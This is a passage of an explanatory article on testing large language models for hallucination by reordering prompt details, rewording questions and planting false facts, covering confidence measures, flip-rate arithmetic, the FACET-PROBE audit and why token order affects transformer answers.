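# Reordered details and adversarial inputs as tests for hallucination in large language models

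## Hallucination, confidence and what changing a prompt can test

A large language model is a program that continues a text piece by piece, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. It will usually answer a question fluently, even if its training did not equip it to answer correctly. A hallucination is an output that states something false or misrepresents the material in the prompt. Catching one ordinarily takes a person or a database that already has the right answer. Testers can also change the prompt, run the model again and compare the answers. Researchers call this deliberate change a perturbation. Some perturbations are harmless changes that the tester draws at random, such as reordering the facts in a prompt. Others are adversarial, meaning that the tester picks them because they are likely to make the model fail.

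Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the use of "hallucination" in work on language to machine translation research in which changing the input sentence produced a translation unrelated to it. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) still has a separate category for "hallucinations under perturbation", where a change as small as a misspelling ruins the translation.

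### Kinds of hallucination

Hallucinations are usually classified by what the output contradicts. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) separates factual errors, which conflict with the world, from faithfulness errors, which conflict with the user's instructions, with supplied text or with another part of the same answer. A model that credits Thomas Edison with inventing the telephone makes a factual error. If a passage places the source of the Nile in the Great Lakes region of central Africa and the model's summary places it in mountain ranges, the model makes a faithfulness error, even if the passage is mistaken. Many papers use "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" instead, but define them less consistently. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) applies "extrinsic" to output that conflicts with training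 data or reality, while Huang and colleagues apply it to output that a reader cannot verify from the source.

Liu and colleagues argue that calling an answer a hallucination requires a reference world (what counts as true) and a conflict policy (which source takes precedence when two disagree). In an example they give, a passage lists Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street, and a model asked where he lives replies that he is fictional and has no real address. The reply is true of the real world but is a hallucination if judged against the passage. Any test that puts a false detail in the prompt depends on the conflict policy.

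Some wrong answers also recur more consistently than others, which matters when the test consists of asking again. At each step a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The software then usually samples, meaning it draws one token at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, lower values make the most likely token even more likely, and at 0 the software always picks that token. At a temperature of 0.5, for example, two tokens with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 end up at about 0.94 and 0.06.

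Asking a model the same question several times can reveal that it is guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the birthday is in autumn. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, call such answers confabulations, meaning that they are wrong and that an irrelevant detail like the random seed can change them. They distinguish these from answers that are consistently wrong, for instance because the training data repeat a common misconception.

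A persistent error is a wrong answer that stays the same. For repeated runs of one prompt, *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) counts an error as persistent if the temperature-0 answer is wrong and 15 further samples at temperature 0.5 all mean the same thing as that answer. Requiring all 15 to match is strict, but the low temperature makes agreement more likely. On two sets of science and trivia questions, larger models made far fewer unstable errors but about as many persistent ones, or slightly more. Detectors that rely on agreement between samples did about as well as chance on persistent errors. Misconceptions that all models learn from the same web pages probably explain only some persistent errors, since Llama 3.1 70B made the same persistent error on just 9.6% of the questions where the smaller Qwen2.5 14B made one.

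### Three measures of confidence

Token-probability confidence is the probability that the model assigns to the words of its answer. It is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, each conditional on everything before it, so long answers score low because of their length. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, describe the common correction, which takes the T-th root of the product for an answer of T tokens. Stated confidence is the number or phrase, such as "fairly sure", that the model outputs when asked how confident it is. Consistency is how often the model gives the same answer when a prompt is repeated or perturbed. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compute it by sampling ten answers to a multiple-choice question and taking the share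 that give the most common option. Free-text answers must first be grouped by meaning, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. Farquhar and colleagues group two answers together when each implies the other.

Such scores are usually judged by calibration and AUROC. Scores are calibrated if they match how often the answers are right, so that 70% of the answers given 70% confidence are correct. AUROC measures only ranking. It is the chance that a detector scores a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random correct one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding the same amount to every score in a calibrated set makes the scores miscalibrated but doesn't change AUROC.

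The three measures often disagree. In *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025) gave school mathematics problems to a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. Its stated confidence averaged 98.8%, but only 65% of its answers were right, and the AUROC of that confidence was 0.548, barely better than chance. The probability of the answer text reached an AUROC of 0.838 on the same kind of problem. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) likewise describes models of 3 to 9 billion parameters that report near-maximum confidence whether they are right or wrong. These results come from small models, and the largest current models may behave differently.

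A model's stated confidence is itself generated text, and it changes with the form of the request. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, put the same questions to five small Qwen2.5 models in different formats. In one, the model stated its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. In another, it could answer for +1 point if right and −2 if wrong, or pass for 0. If the probability of being right is p, answering earns p − 2(1 − p), or 3p − 2, points on average, which is positive when p exceeds two thirds. A model that is 90% sure should therefore always answer. Yet the models passed in 26.8% of the cases where the stated confidence was 90 or more. Stated confidence was also almost unrelated to agreement among sampled answers, with a rank correlation of 0.086.

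How well token probability is calibrated compared with other measures of confidence depends on the task. Terranova and colleagues tested 23 model variants and found that on multiple-choice questions token probability was the best calibrated of the three measures, followed by consistency and then stated numbers. In free text, it was less well calibrated than hedging words. An answer can have a low token probability because the model had many ways to phrase it, regardless of whether the content is right. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) examines whether stated confidence is just a readout of token probability, and work summarised in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* suggests that stated confidence carries some further information.

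An answer's token probability also depends on the text before it. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held each answer fixed and measured its probability in different contexts. The average was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer. In 8 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, the choice of context alone changed whether token probability or stated confidence had the higher AUROC. Every perturbation test changes the text before the answer, so token probability can shift substantially even when the answer stays the same.

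Most perturbation tests use consistency because it requires neither access to the model's internals nor trust in its self-report. However, consistency can't reveal an error the model keeps repeating, so a model that gives the same wrong answer fifteen times gets a perfect score.

Developers often use confidence measures to decide when a model should abstain, meaning decline to answer or say that it does not know. Hobelsberger and colleagues combined token probability with agreement among samples and kept only answers that scored above 0.8. Accuracy on trivia questions rose from 60.8% to 87.1%, but almost half the questions went unanswered. Models do not readily abstain unless prompted, which Kalai and colleagues attribute to benchmarks that give both a wrong answer and "I don't know" a score of zero, so a guess can only help. A perturbation test has to count abstentions separately because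 a model can change its response without saying anything false, by answering one version of a question and declining another.

### What a changed answer shows

Software testers faced the same problem earlier, with programs whose correct output nobody knew in advance. Their solution, metamorphic testing, checks a relation between outputs. For example, if input x₂ paraphrases input x₁, a program f should satisfy f(x₁) = f(x₂), whatever the correct output is. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to language models with two kinds of test, neither of which needs labelled answers. An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the output, such as swapping one city for another in a tweet whose sentiment the model has to classify. A directional test makes a change that should affect the output in a known direction. For example, adding "You are lame." to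 a tweet about an airline should not make the predicted sentiment more positive.

An invariance test measures whether a model's answer stays the same when the prompt changes but its meaning does not. If the question has a single correct answer, two different answers cannot both be right, so the tester can detect an error without looking anything up. Two identical answers are much weaker evidence of correctness, since both may be wrong.

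A changed answer is evidence of a fault only if the change to the prompt preserved its meaning, and often it doesn't. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, collected 191 metamorphic relations, which are rules for how an output should respond to a change in the input, from earlier work and ran 36 of them on three models. The outputs broke the expected relation in 18% of tests on average. They checked 937 of the violations by hand and found that only about 60% were real faults. Shuffling details is less likely than paraphrasing to change the meaning, provided their order carries no information for the question. Sampling can also cause false alarms because some answers would have changed anyway, so a careful tester also reruns the unchanged prompt.

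How the tester found the perturbation affects what a failure means. Rewordings drawn at random give an estimate of how often an ordinary rewording changes the answer. Someone selects an adversarial rewording, perhaps after hundreds of attempts, because it raises the chance of a wrong answer. It proves that a harmful wording exists but provides very little evidence of how common such wordings are.

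A model should treat a prompt the same way after its details are shuffled, but if the tester adds a planted falsehood (a fabricated detail), the model should object to it or leave it out of the answer. Liu and colleagues describe a question that places Freedonia on the east coast above New York and asks for its capital, while a retrieved document explains that Freedonia is a fictional country from a Marx Brothers film. If the document takes precedence over the question, a model that names a capital has hallucinated. Without a stated policy on which takes precedence, the case is open to dispute, because accepting what the user wrote can also be considered faithful.

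### The Marie Curie example

A small sum shows each test at work. The prompt reads:

> Marie Curie was born in 1867. She shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903. She won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911. How old did she turn in the year she won her second Nobel Prize?

The second prize came in 1911, and 1911 − 1867 = 44. This example is meant to show the form of the tests, and current models should find it easy. *HalluWorld* (2026), a benchmark run on a dozen models, found that the frontier models make almost no mistakes about information directly in front of them, though they still hallucinate about things they saw earlier.

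Three facts can stand in six orders. One shuffled version is:

> She won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911. Marie Curie was born in 1867. She shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903. How old did she turn in the year of her second Nobel Prize?

The answer is still 44, because each fact includes its own date. A model that took "second" to mean the second prize mentioned would now use 1903 and answer 36. Without the prize dates, the order of the facts would matter, because a reader would have only that order to go by.

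A reworded version might run:

> Marie Curie was born in 1867. She shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics and won the 1911 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. How old did she turn in the year she won her second Nobel Prize?

The answer is again 44. A tester can make a mistake when rewording the question. Asking how old she was when that year began changes the correct answer to 43, even though the variation looks harmless.

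To plant a falsehood, the tester adds a sentence to the original prompt: "She won the Nobel Prize in Medicine in 1907." Curie never won that prize. A model that accepts the sentence counts 1907 as the year of her second award and answers 40. The arithmetic is right and the answer follows the prompt, so 40 would be correct under a policy that treats the prompt as the only authority, as it might be for a piece of fiction. It is a factual error when the question is about the real Marie Curie. A good response gives 44, whether or not it points out the error in the prompt.

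Another change is to ask about her first Nobel Prize. The answer should then be 36, so a model that has simply memorised "44" will get it wrong. The table gives the right response to each kind of change when the question is about the real person.

| Change to the prompt | In the Curie example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| None (same-order control) | The same prompt, run again | 44 |
| Random reordering | The three facts in another order | 44 |
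| Random rewording | "How old did she turn…" | 44 |
| Adversarial rewording | A wording with the same meaning, selected because it causes errors | 44 |
| Irrelevant detail | A true addition, such as her birth in Warsaw | 44, with the detail playing no part |
| Planted falsehood | A medicine prize in 1907 | 44, correcting the false prize or leaving it out |
| Change of meaning | "First" in place of "second" | 36 |

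## Measuring how often answers change when details are reordered

The Curie prompt has three facts and therefore six possible orders, so a tester can try them all. Ten facts can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders, so testers normally try only a few. The result then depends on which orders they pick, how they compare the answers and how often the model changes its answer even when the order stays the same.

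Some earlier tests shuffled the input once and compared overall scores. *The Order Effect* (Guan, Roosta and colleagues, 2025) did this with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. When GPT-4o mini judged whether two sentences meant the same thing, its F1 score, which balances false alarms against missed matches, was 0.67 whichever sentence came first. The model may still have changed many of its answers, because a switch from right to wrong can cancel a switch from wrong to right. Testers have to compare answers question by question to find such changes.

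### Choosing what to shuffle

A test can shuffle single facts, answer options, passages, whole documents or images. Sets are the cleanest case, because a set by definition has no order. In *On the Brittleness of LLMs*, Hergert, Berend and colleagues (2025) gave seven models more than 60 million prompts in total. They asked, for example, whether the set {"Hearts", "Diamonds", "Clubs", "Spades"} contains "North", and listed the elements in every possible order. Llama 3.3 70B answered correctly when asked whether (Hearts, Clubs, Spades) contains "East", but incorrectly when Clubs and Spades were swapped.

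Sentences in ordinary text often depend on the ones before them, so each unit being reordered has to be large enough to make sense on its own. *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles* (2026) describes a test on clinical notes about children with suspected appendicitis. The testers rearranged each note in two blocks because shuffling all the sentences would have made it incoherent. In *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026), a study of medical diagnosis, the testers first shuffled evidence within each clinical stage and mixed the stages only when they needed more distinct orders. Reordering changed between 29.0% and 52.9% of the final outcomes.

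The tester then has to check that the order carries no meaning. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, sampled 1,140 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 school and university subjects. They found 78 with options such as "all of the above". Such an option was the correct answer to 41 of the questions, and in 37 of those it came last. If a shuffle moves "all of the above" to the top of the list, nothing is above it, so a model that changes its answer has not made a mistake.

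Questions that refer to "the second image" have the same problem. Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, removed such questions from the image results of FACET-PROBE, their audit of 18 models. Otherwise, a model that correctly followed the new numbering could have been counted as unstable. They excluded 52 of the 70 questions from one dataset, Mantis-Eval, and 5 of the 200 from another, MedFrameQA, which left mostly questions about medical images.

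A ranked list of documents is harder to classify. A search engine puts its highest-scoring documents first, so a model that gives the top one more weight is using real information, unless the tester tells it that the order is arbitrary. But *Stable-RAG* (2026) reports that models sometimes contradict the document containing the answer even when it comes first, an error that the ranking doesn't justify.

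### Drawing the orders and matching the answers

Four answer options have 24 possible orders, and a tester can run them all. Rotating the options takes only four orders (ABCD, DABC, CDAB and BCDA) and puts each option in each position once. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) used rotations for most of its tests on 41 open-weight models, meaning models whose parameters anyone can download. In FACET-PROBE, Paruchuri and colleagues drew six different orders at random for each question. If a question had fewer than six possible orders, as when there were only two documents to reorder, they used all of them and repeated some.

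Every model should get the same orders, since otherwise one model may look more stable because it got easier orders by chance. In *Stable Scores, Unstable Answers* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions about videos, every model got the same ten orders for each question. The answer changed at least once on 63.5% of the questions with three options and 50.2% of those with four.

Before counting changes, the tester must match each answer letter to the option it stood for. Suppose the Curie question offers four ages: A) 36, B) 40, C) 43 and D) 44. If one rotation moves 44 to A, a model that answers D before the rotation and A after it has kept its answer. A model that answers A every time has changed its answer, because A stands for a different age in each rotation.

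Free-text answers are harder to compare. Several FACET-PROBE datasets call for whole paragraphs, and the wording differed between orders for 81% to 99% of the questions. Paruchuri and colleagues therefore had another language model judge whether the answers meant the same thing. To check the judge, they counted how often answers switched between right and wrong on 181 questions with short known answers. The judge's flip rates were 4.8 to 11.1 percentage points higher. Part of that gap comes from a difference in counting rather than judge error, because a change from one wrong answer to another counts as a flip for the judge but not in the check.

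### The flip rate

The flip rate is the share of questions whose answer changes at least once over a fixed number of orders. For N questions,

> flip rate = (number of questions with more than one distinct answer) / N

Suppose six orders of one question produce the answers A, A, A, A, B and C, where the letters now stand for contents. The ordinary flip rate counts this question as flipped, just as it would if only one answer differed from the rest or all six differed from each other. *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (Liu, Go and colleagues, 2026) reports the pairwise flip rate, which is the share of answer pairs that disagree. Six answers form 6 × 5 / 2 = 15 pairs. The four A's make 4 × 3 / 2 = 6 agreeing pairs, so the other 9 disagree and the pairwise flip rate is 9/15, or 0.6. With five A's and one B, it would be 5/15, or about 0.33.

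Trying more orders can raise the flip rate but never lower it, because later answers cannot undo a disagreement. If a model gives its usual answer with a probability of 95% under each order, independently of the others, and a single alternative the rest of the time, the chance that K answers are not all the same is 1 − 0.95ᴷ − 0.05ᴷ. This chance is 9.5% for two orders, 26.5% for six and 70.8% for 24, even though the model is equally consistent in all three cases. The expected share of disagreeing pairs stays at 9.5%.

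For the models that Ok and colleagues ran under all 24 orders of four options, the average flip rate was 37.7% with four rotations and 47.2% with all 24 orders. Flip rates from two studies are therefore comparable only if both used the same number of orders, and the number can vary even within one study. In *Maya a1*, Khan and L (2026) rotated the options of questions that had three or five, but drew six random orders for questions with 12, so a question with three options had three chances for the answer to change and one with 12 had six.

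The number of orders tested also makes one result about decision models harder to interpret. These models assign a probability to each option on a list instead of writing text. Liu, Go and colleagues compared a model's average accuracy with its worst-case accuracy, the share of questions it gets right under every order tested. For OpenAI's Decisions API, worst-case accuracy was 97.8% of the average with four options but only 44.2% with 151. They tested as many orders as there were options, so a question with 151 options counted as correct only if the model got it right 151 times. A model that was right 99% of the time, independently under each order, would get all four orders right on 96% of questions and all 151 right on 22%. Real answers to the same question are far from independent, so this example exaggerates the effect, but the extra orders probably explain some of the drop.

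If a question has a single correct answer, a model that changes its answer when the details are reordered must be wrong at least once, so its accuracy limits how often it can flip. N questions, each asked in K orders, give NK answers, and a model with average accuracy A gets NK(1 − A) of them wrong. Each flipped question accounts for at least one of these errors, so the flip rate cannot exceed K(1 − A), as Ok and colleagues point out. A model that is 95% accurate over four orders can flip on at most 20% of questions.

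The flip rate can still be many times the error rate. Hergert and colleagues found that their models answered 98.6% of the set prompts correctly on average, yet the share of questions with inconsistent answers was well above the error rate. A question counts as inconsistent if the model gets it wrong in just one of 24 orders, even though the other 23 answers are right. Giving the same wrong answer in every order does not count as a flip.

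### The same-order control

Sampling can change the answer to an unchanged prompt, and some variation can remain even at a temperature of 0. Servers process requests in batches, and a batch's contents can alter the rounding in the model's arithmetic enough to change which of two nearly tied tokens it picks. *Exact on Paper* (2026) reports that restarting the same model server changed 3.01% of the answers and 24.56% of the full texts. Both figures fell to zero with a setting that makes each result independent of its batch.

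A same-order control measures this background variation. The tester runs the unchanged prompt as many times as there are orders, computes a flip rate from those runs and subtracts it:

> order excess = flip rate with reordering − flip rate without reordering

If answers change on 20% of questions across six orders of the details and on 11% across six identical runs, the order excess is 9 percentage points. Both tests need the same number of runs, because more runs raise the share of questions whose answers change.

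In some tests, reordering changes answers much more often than repeating the same prompt does. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (2026) reports that reordering the options changed 20.0% of the labels the decision model Jev gave to a set of questions, while repeating identical requests changed 1 label in 60. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a smaller gap for GPT models, whose answers to logic problems agreed 2.3 to 7.9 percentage points less often across reshuffled versions than across identical prompts.

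The subtraction compares rates, so it can't identify which questions flipped because of their order. It also works poorly when a model is very noisy. If most questions flip across identical runs, few stable questions are left for reordering to change, and the difference can be close to zero or even negative by chance. Testers also usually repeat only the original order, so if the model is noisier under other orders, the subtraction removes too little noise and overstates the effect of order.

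### The FACET-PROBE audit

Paruchuri and colleagues ran FACET-PROBE on 18 models between 4 and 25 May 2026. Six were closed models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and ChatGPT 5.5. The other 12 were open-weight models with 0.8 to 38 billion parameters. All 18 accept images as well as text. The audit used 70 to 200 questions from each of 12 datasets, covered five kinds of material and took more than 400,000 runs. The table gives the flip rates over six orders.

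| What was reordered | Average of 18 models | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer options | 36% | 9% (ChatGPT 5.5) | 79% (Qwen3.5 0.8B) |
| Passages of evidence | 41% | 13% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 72% (Qwen3.5 0.8B) |
| Ranked documents | 26% | 8% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 41% (Qwen3.5 0.8B and 2B) |
| Images | 24% | 10% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 58% (Qwen3.5 2B) |
| Text and images mixed | 50% | 24% (ChatGPT 5.5) | 84% (Qwen3.5 0.8B) |

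Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest average flip rate across the five kinds of material, at 13.4%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 17%, Gemini 3 Flash at 18% and ChatGPT 5.5 at 19%. These gaps are too small to establish a ranking, because the margin of error is about 8 percentage points for a sample of 150 questions. The comparison between companies is also uneven. Paruchuri and colleagues ran the Gemini models at temperature 0, but Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems didn't accept that setting, so sampling may have raised Claude's and ChatGPT's flip rates.

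The kinds of material are also hard to compare, since each has its own datasets. In two of the datasets with passages, the supplied text does not always contain the answer, so some of the changed answers there may come from a model guessing differently each time.

#### How much of the flipping comes from order

The same-order control covered only the two Gemini models. Paruchuri and colleagues report eight combinations of model and dataset at temperature 0, or six after excluding the two that use Mantis-Eval, where most questions refer to image position.

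On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the order of answer options accounted for about 51% to 75% of the flip rate. On the medical images of MedFrameQA, Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped on 10% of questions with reordering and 3% without, and Gemini 3 Flash flipped on 14% and 10%. On MedXpertQA, which pairs medical questions with retrieved passages, the rates were 20% and 11% for Pro, and 21% and 15% for Flash. Reordering made answers less stable in all six combinations of model and dataset, but most of Flash's flips on the two medical datasets would probably have happened without it.

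Higher temperatures hid most of the effect. When answer options were reordered, the order excess for Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 5.2 percentage points at temperature 0 to an average of 1.7 at temperatures of 0.7 and 1, where randomness became the main source of changed answers.

The evidence for the other closed models is less direct. In a separate check, Paruchuri and colleagues called all six closed models three times for each question and order. Answers to the three identical calls differed 6.3% of the time for Claude Opus 4.7 but 28.7% of the time for ChatGPT 5.5, which is higher than its average flip rate in the main audit. Using the majority answer should remove much of this noise, yet it changed the flip rates by no more than 4 percentage points. This suggests that order matters for these models too, although the size of the effect is uncertain.

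#### Separating order noise from systematic bias

A particular order of details may affect answers to some questions but not others, or it may shift answers across a whole dataset in the same direction. Paruchuri and colleagues separate these effects with item-response theory, a method from exam statistics. In its basic form, the chance that a test-taker gets a question right depends on the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty.

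They add two further terms. The first, systematic bias, is a shift shared by every question in a dataset when it appears in a particular order, such as the third of its six. The second is a shift specific to one question in one order, and the spread of these shifts is the order noise. If answers changed more under the third order across the whole dataset, the calculation would attribute that to bias. If they changed more for one question and less for another, it would count that as noise. To measure stability, they replace "right" with "the same as this model's most common answer to the question".

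Order noise was lowest for answer options and about three times as high for mixed text and images, but the plausible ranges for the two overlap. Estimated bias was close to zero for everything except mixed text and images, where using an AI judge may have inflated the estimate.

Models may still favour certain positions when the bias is near zero, because "third order" just means the third shuffle drawn, which can put the correct option first in one question and last in another. Both terms also apply to all 18 models, so the noise term picks up orders that affect many models at once but can miss an order that affects only one.

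#### Where order made no difference

Reordering had almost no effect in two tests on the Gemini models. In one, each model had to choose a software tool from a list of descriptions. When the request clearly pointed to one tool, reordering the descriptions changed none of the 200 answers. On a harder set of requests, however, reordering changed the answer on 51.7% of requests for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 55.0% for Gemini 3 Flash.

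The second test reordered the worked examples that came before a question. At most 0.5% of answers changed on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with between 32% and 54% on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks. Paruchuri and colleagues suggest that the rates differ because a mathematics problem has one answer, while many different programs can solve the same task. If so, some of the changes on HumanEval are harmless.

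The main audit excludes the results of another test, which reordered the turns of a conversation. On one dataset in that test, the models were right only 0.7% of the time even in the original order, so the flip rate there was not meaningful.

#### Capability and flip rate

More capable models changed their answers less often. Across the 18 models, the rank correlation between estimated capability and average flip rate was about −0.95, where −1 would mean that the flip rate always fell as capability rose. In the Qwen3.5 family, the flip rate fell from 57% for the smallest model to 29% for the largest, excluding one of the five kinds of material. In the InternVL3.5 family, it fell from 37% at 4 billion parameters to 32% at 14 billion, then rose to 33% at 38 billion.

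Part of this relationship is arithmetic, because a model that makes few errors can't flip often. Paruchuri and colleagues also estimated capability from the same answers they used to count flips. Ok and colleagues found the same correlation of −0.95 between accuracy and flip rate across their 41 open-weight models and 12 benchmarks. To avoid using the same answers for both measures, they also measured accuracy on one group of questions and flips on another, and the correlation was still −0.94.

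A more accurate model can still change its answers more often. On MMLU, Hanna and Feng found that Claude Haiku 4.5 was more accurate than GPT-4.1 mini (84.5% against 81.8%) but changed its answers slightly more often (22.5% against 20.3%).

### Newer models

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of FACET-PROBE on models released since May 2026. The nearest substitute is a small test by Ok and colleagues on three OpenAI models. They asked each model MMLU questions under four rotations of the options, then repeated the questions in their original order. They allowed only one-letter replies.

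| Model | Flip rate over four orders | Disagreement between two calls, same order | Disagreement between two calls, different orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.6% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 11.6% | 6.2% | 6.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 34.2% | 16.8% | 21.0% |

The last two columns can be compared fairly because each involves two calls. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra changed their answers about as often when the order changed as when the same question was repeated. Only GPT-6 Luna changed its answers clearly more often when the order changed. If two identical calls to GPT-6.1 Sol disagree 1.7% of the time, four identical calls should produce a changed answer on roughly 3% of questions, so repetition alone would account for most of the 3.6% observed. MMLU consists of text questions with answer options, so these results don't show how the models handle reordered documents or images.

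## Why order changes answers and what reduces the effect

A language model always receives facts in some order, as a sequence of tokens. The transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, uses each token's position in its calculations. Reordering the facts therefore changes the calculation and may change the answer.

### How order enters the calculation

A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers and revises this representation layer by layer. In each layer, a step called attention adds information from other tokens. Positional encoding adjusts attention according to the tokens' positions, so the model can distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". The causal mask limits each token to information from itself and the tokens before it.

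In the original Curie prompt, the sentence about the 1911 prize comes after her name and birth year, so the representation of "1911" can include information about both. In the shuffled version, that sentence comes first, so "She" has nobody to refer to yet, and the mask prevents the model from revising the sentence's representations once the name appears. The model has to connect the facts while it processes the question or writes the answer.

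In *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Cheng, Zhang and Qiu (2026) tested both causes by altering the calculation inside three small models that accept images and text. They put the answer options in all 24 orders. In different runs, they gave each option the same position numbers in every order, fixed the mask, which determines which options can draw on which others, or did both. Unaltered, LLaVA-1.5 gave the same answer in every order on 49% of 75 questions. Fixing only the positions lowered that to 20%, and fixing only the mask lowered it to 27%, probably because either change alone creates a mismatch that the model never met in training. Fixing both raised it to 96%, and the other two models reached about 95%. However, LLaVA's average accuracy fell from 38.9% to 32.4%.

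A model can also answer correctly across different orders while representing those orders differently. Tao (2026), in *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning*, gave 16 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters rules such as F(3) = 7 and G(7) = −2, mixed with rules they didn't need, and asked for results such as G(F(3)). Each of 100 problems appeared in the same 50 orders. Models that solved more problems had internal representations that differed more clearly between orders. The rank correlation was 0.86 in the setting with the fewest rules. For three-step problems, it was 0.62 and no longer statistically significant after adjusting for model size. Perhaps better models encode each rule's position so that they can retrieve it later, but a correlation can't establish that.

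### Premises in logic and mathematics

The best-known evidence that order affects reasoning comes from models that are now several generations old. *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2024) tested models on logic problems in made-up words, with facts such as "Alice is fum" and rules such as "If fum, then wozz". The model had to prove a conclusion, and an answer counted as correct only if every step of the proof was valid. The proofs needed 4 to 12 rules, and some problems also included 5 or 10 irrelevant ones. Counting each ordering separately, there were 27,000 problems.

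In the study's forward order, the rules appear in the sequence in which the proof uses them. Kendall's tau measures how far other orders depart from it by comparing every pair of rules. Tau is 1 if all pairs are in the forward order, 0 if half are and −1 if none are. For three rules A, B and C, the order B, A, C keeps two pairs and reverses one, so tau is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. The table gives results for proofs with 12 rules and no useless ones.

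| Order of the rules (tau) | GPT-4-turbo: correct | GPT-4-turbo: invented a fact | PaLM 2-L: correct | PaLM 2-L: invented a fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward (1) | 96.5% | 1.5% | 88.0% | 8.5% |
| 0.5 | 76.0% | 11.5% | 74.5% | 14.5% |
| 0 | 82.0% | 10.0% | 65.5% | 21.5% |
| −0.5 | 84.5% | 10.0% | 59.5% | 29.0% |
| Backward (−1) | 84.0% | 12.5% | 57.5% | 30.0% |

PaLM 2-L's accuracy fell by 30.5 percentage points between the forward and backward orders. GPT-3.5-turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, the two weaker models in the study, lost more than 40 points on some shorter proofs. Adding rules the proof didn't need made the effect of order larger.

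Chen and colleagues explain that the models tended to apply the rules in the order listed. When the next rule required a fact that a model had not yet proved, it sometimes made up the fact and carried on. These invented facts are faithfulness errors, and changing the order of the rules alone made them more common.

The same study includes R-GSM, a set of 220 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, each paired with a version whose sentences are reordered. In one reordered problem, Thomas withdraws $1,000 in $20 bills. After getting home, he spends half of the remaining bills, triples his money and changes it all into $5 bills. His loss of 10 bills on the way home is mentioned only after these steps. The loss comes before the spending, so he has 40 bills left, spends 20, triples the remaining $400 to $1,200 and ends with 240 bills. A model that followed the order of the sentences subtracted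 the 10 bills at the end and answered 290. All four models solved the original version but failed this one.

On R-GSM, GPT-4-turbo's accuracy fell from 94.1% on the original problems to 85.0% on the reordered ones, and GPT-3.5-turbo's fell from 67.3% to 51.8%. Chen and colleagues found candidate orders with a program that tried one order after another until a model failed, and they could use that order if it left the correct answer unchanged. The drops therefore don't estimate the effect of a random shuffle. R-GSM is closer to an adversarial test than the logic task is, because the orders in the logic task did not depend on the models' answers.

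Newer models lose less accuracy to reordering alone, at least on simple problems. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* describes a test about a line of up to 1,024 people. The model reads sentences such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and says whether one person is in front of another. Reshuffling the sentences changed the accuracy of GPT models by at most 1.4 percentage points. Also rewriting them, for example as "Bob is behind Amy", lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy by another 9.1 points and GPT-5's by another 11.2. The task may understate the effect of order because the question is always about the two ends of the line, so a single sentence can reveal the answer without the model having to follow the chain.

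Order still matters on harder logic problems for reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) asked four models whether a set of logical clauses could all be true at once. Shuffling the clauses had a statistically significant effect on every type of problem and improved the results on one type. The paper's explanation is that related clauses placed side by side had led the models to settle too early on a wrong reading of the structure.

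No single order seems to suit every model. GPT-4-turbo did better with the rules fully reversed than slightly shuffled, while PaLM 2-L did worst with them reversed. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models also differed on one kind of inference from generalisations that allow exceptions. Putting the specific premise before the general one raised Code Llama 13B from 0% to about 80% correct but made GPT-4 Turbo worse.

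### Uncertainty and position in multiple-choice questions

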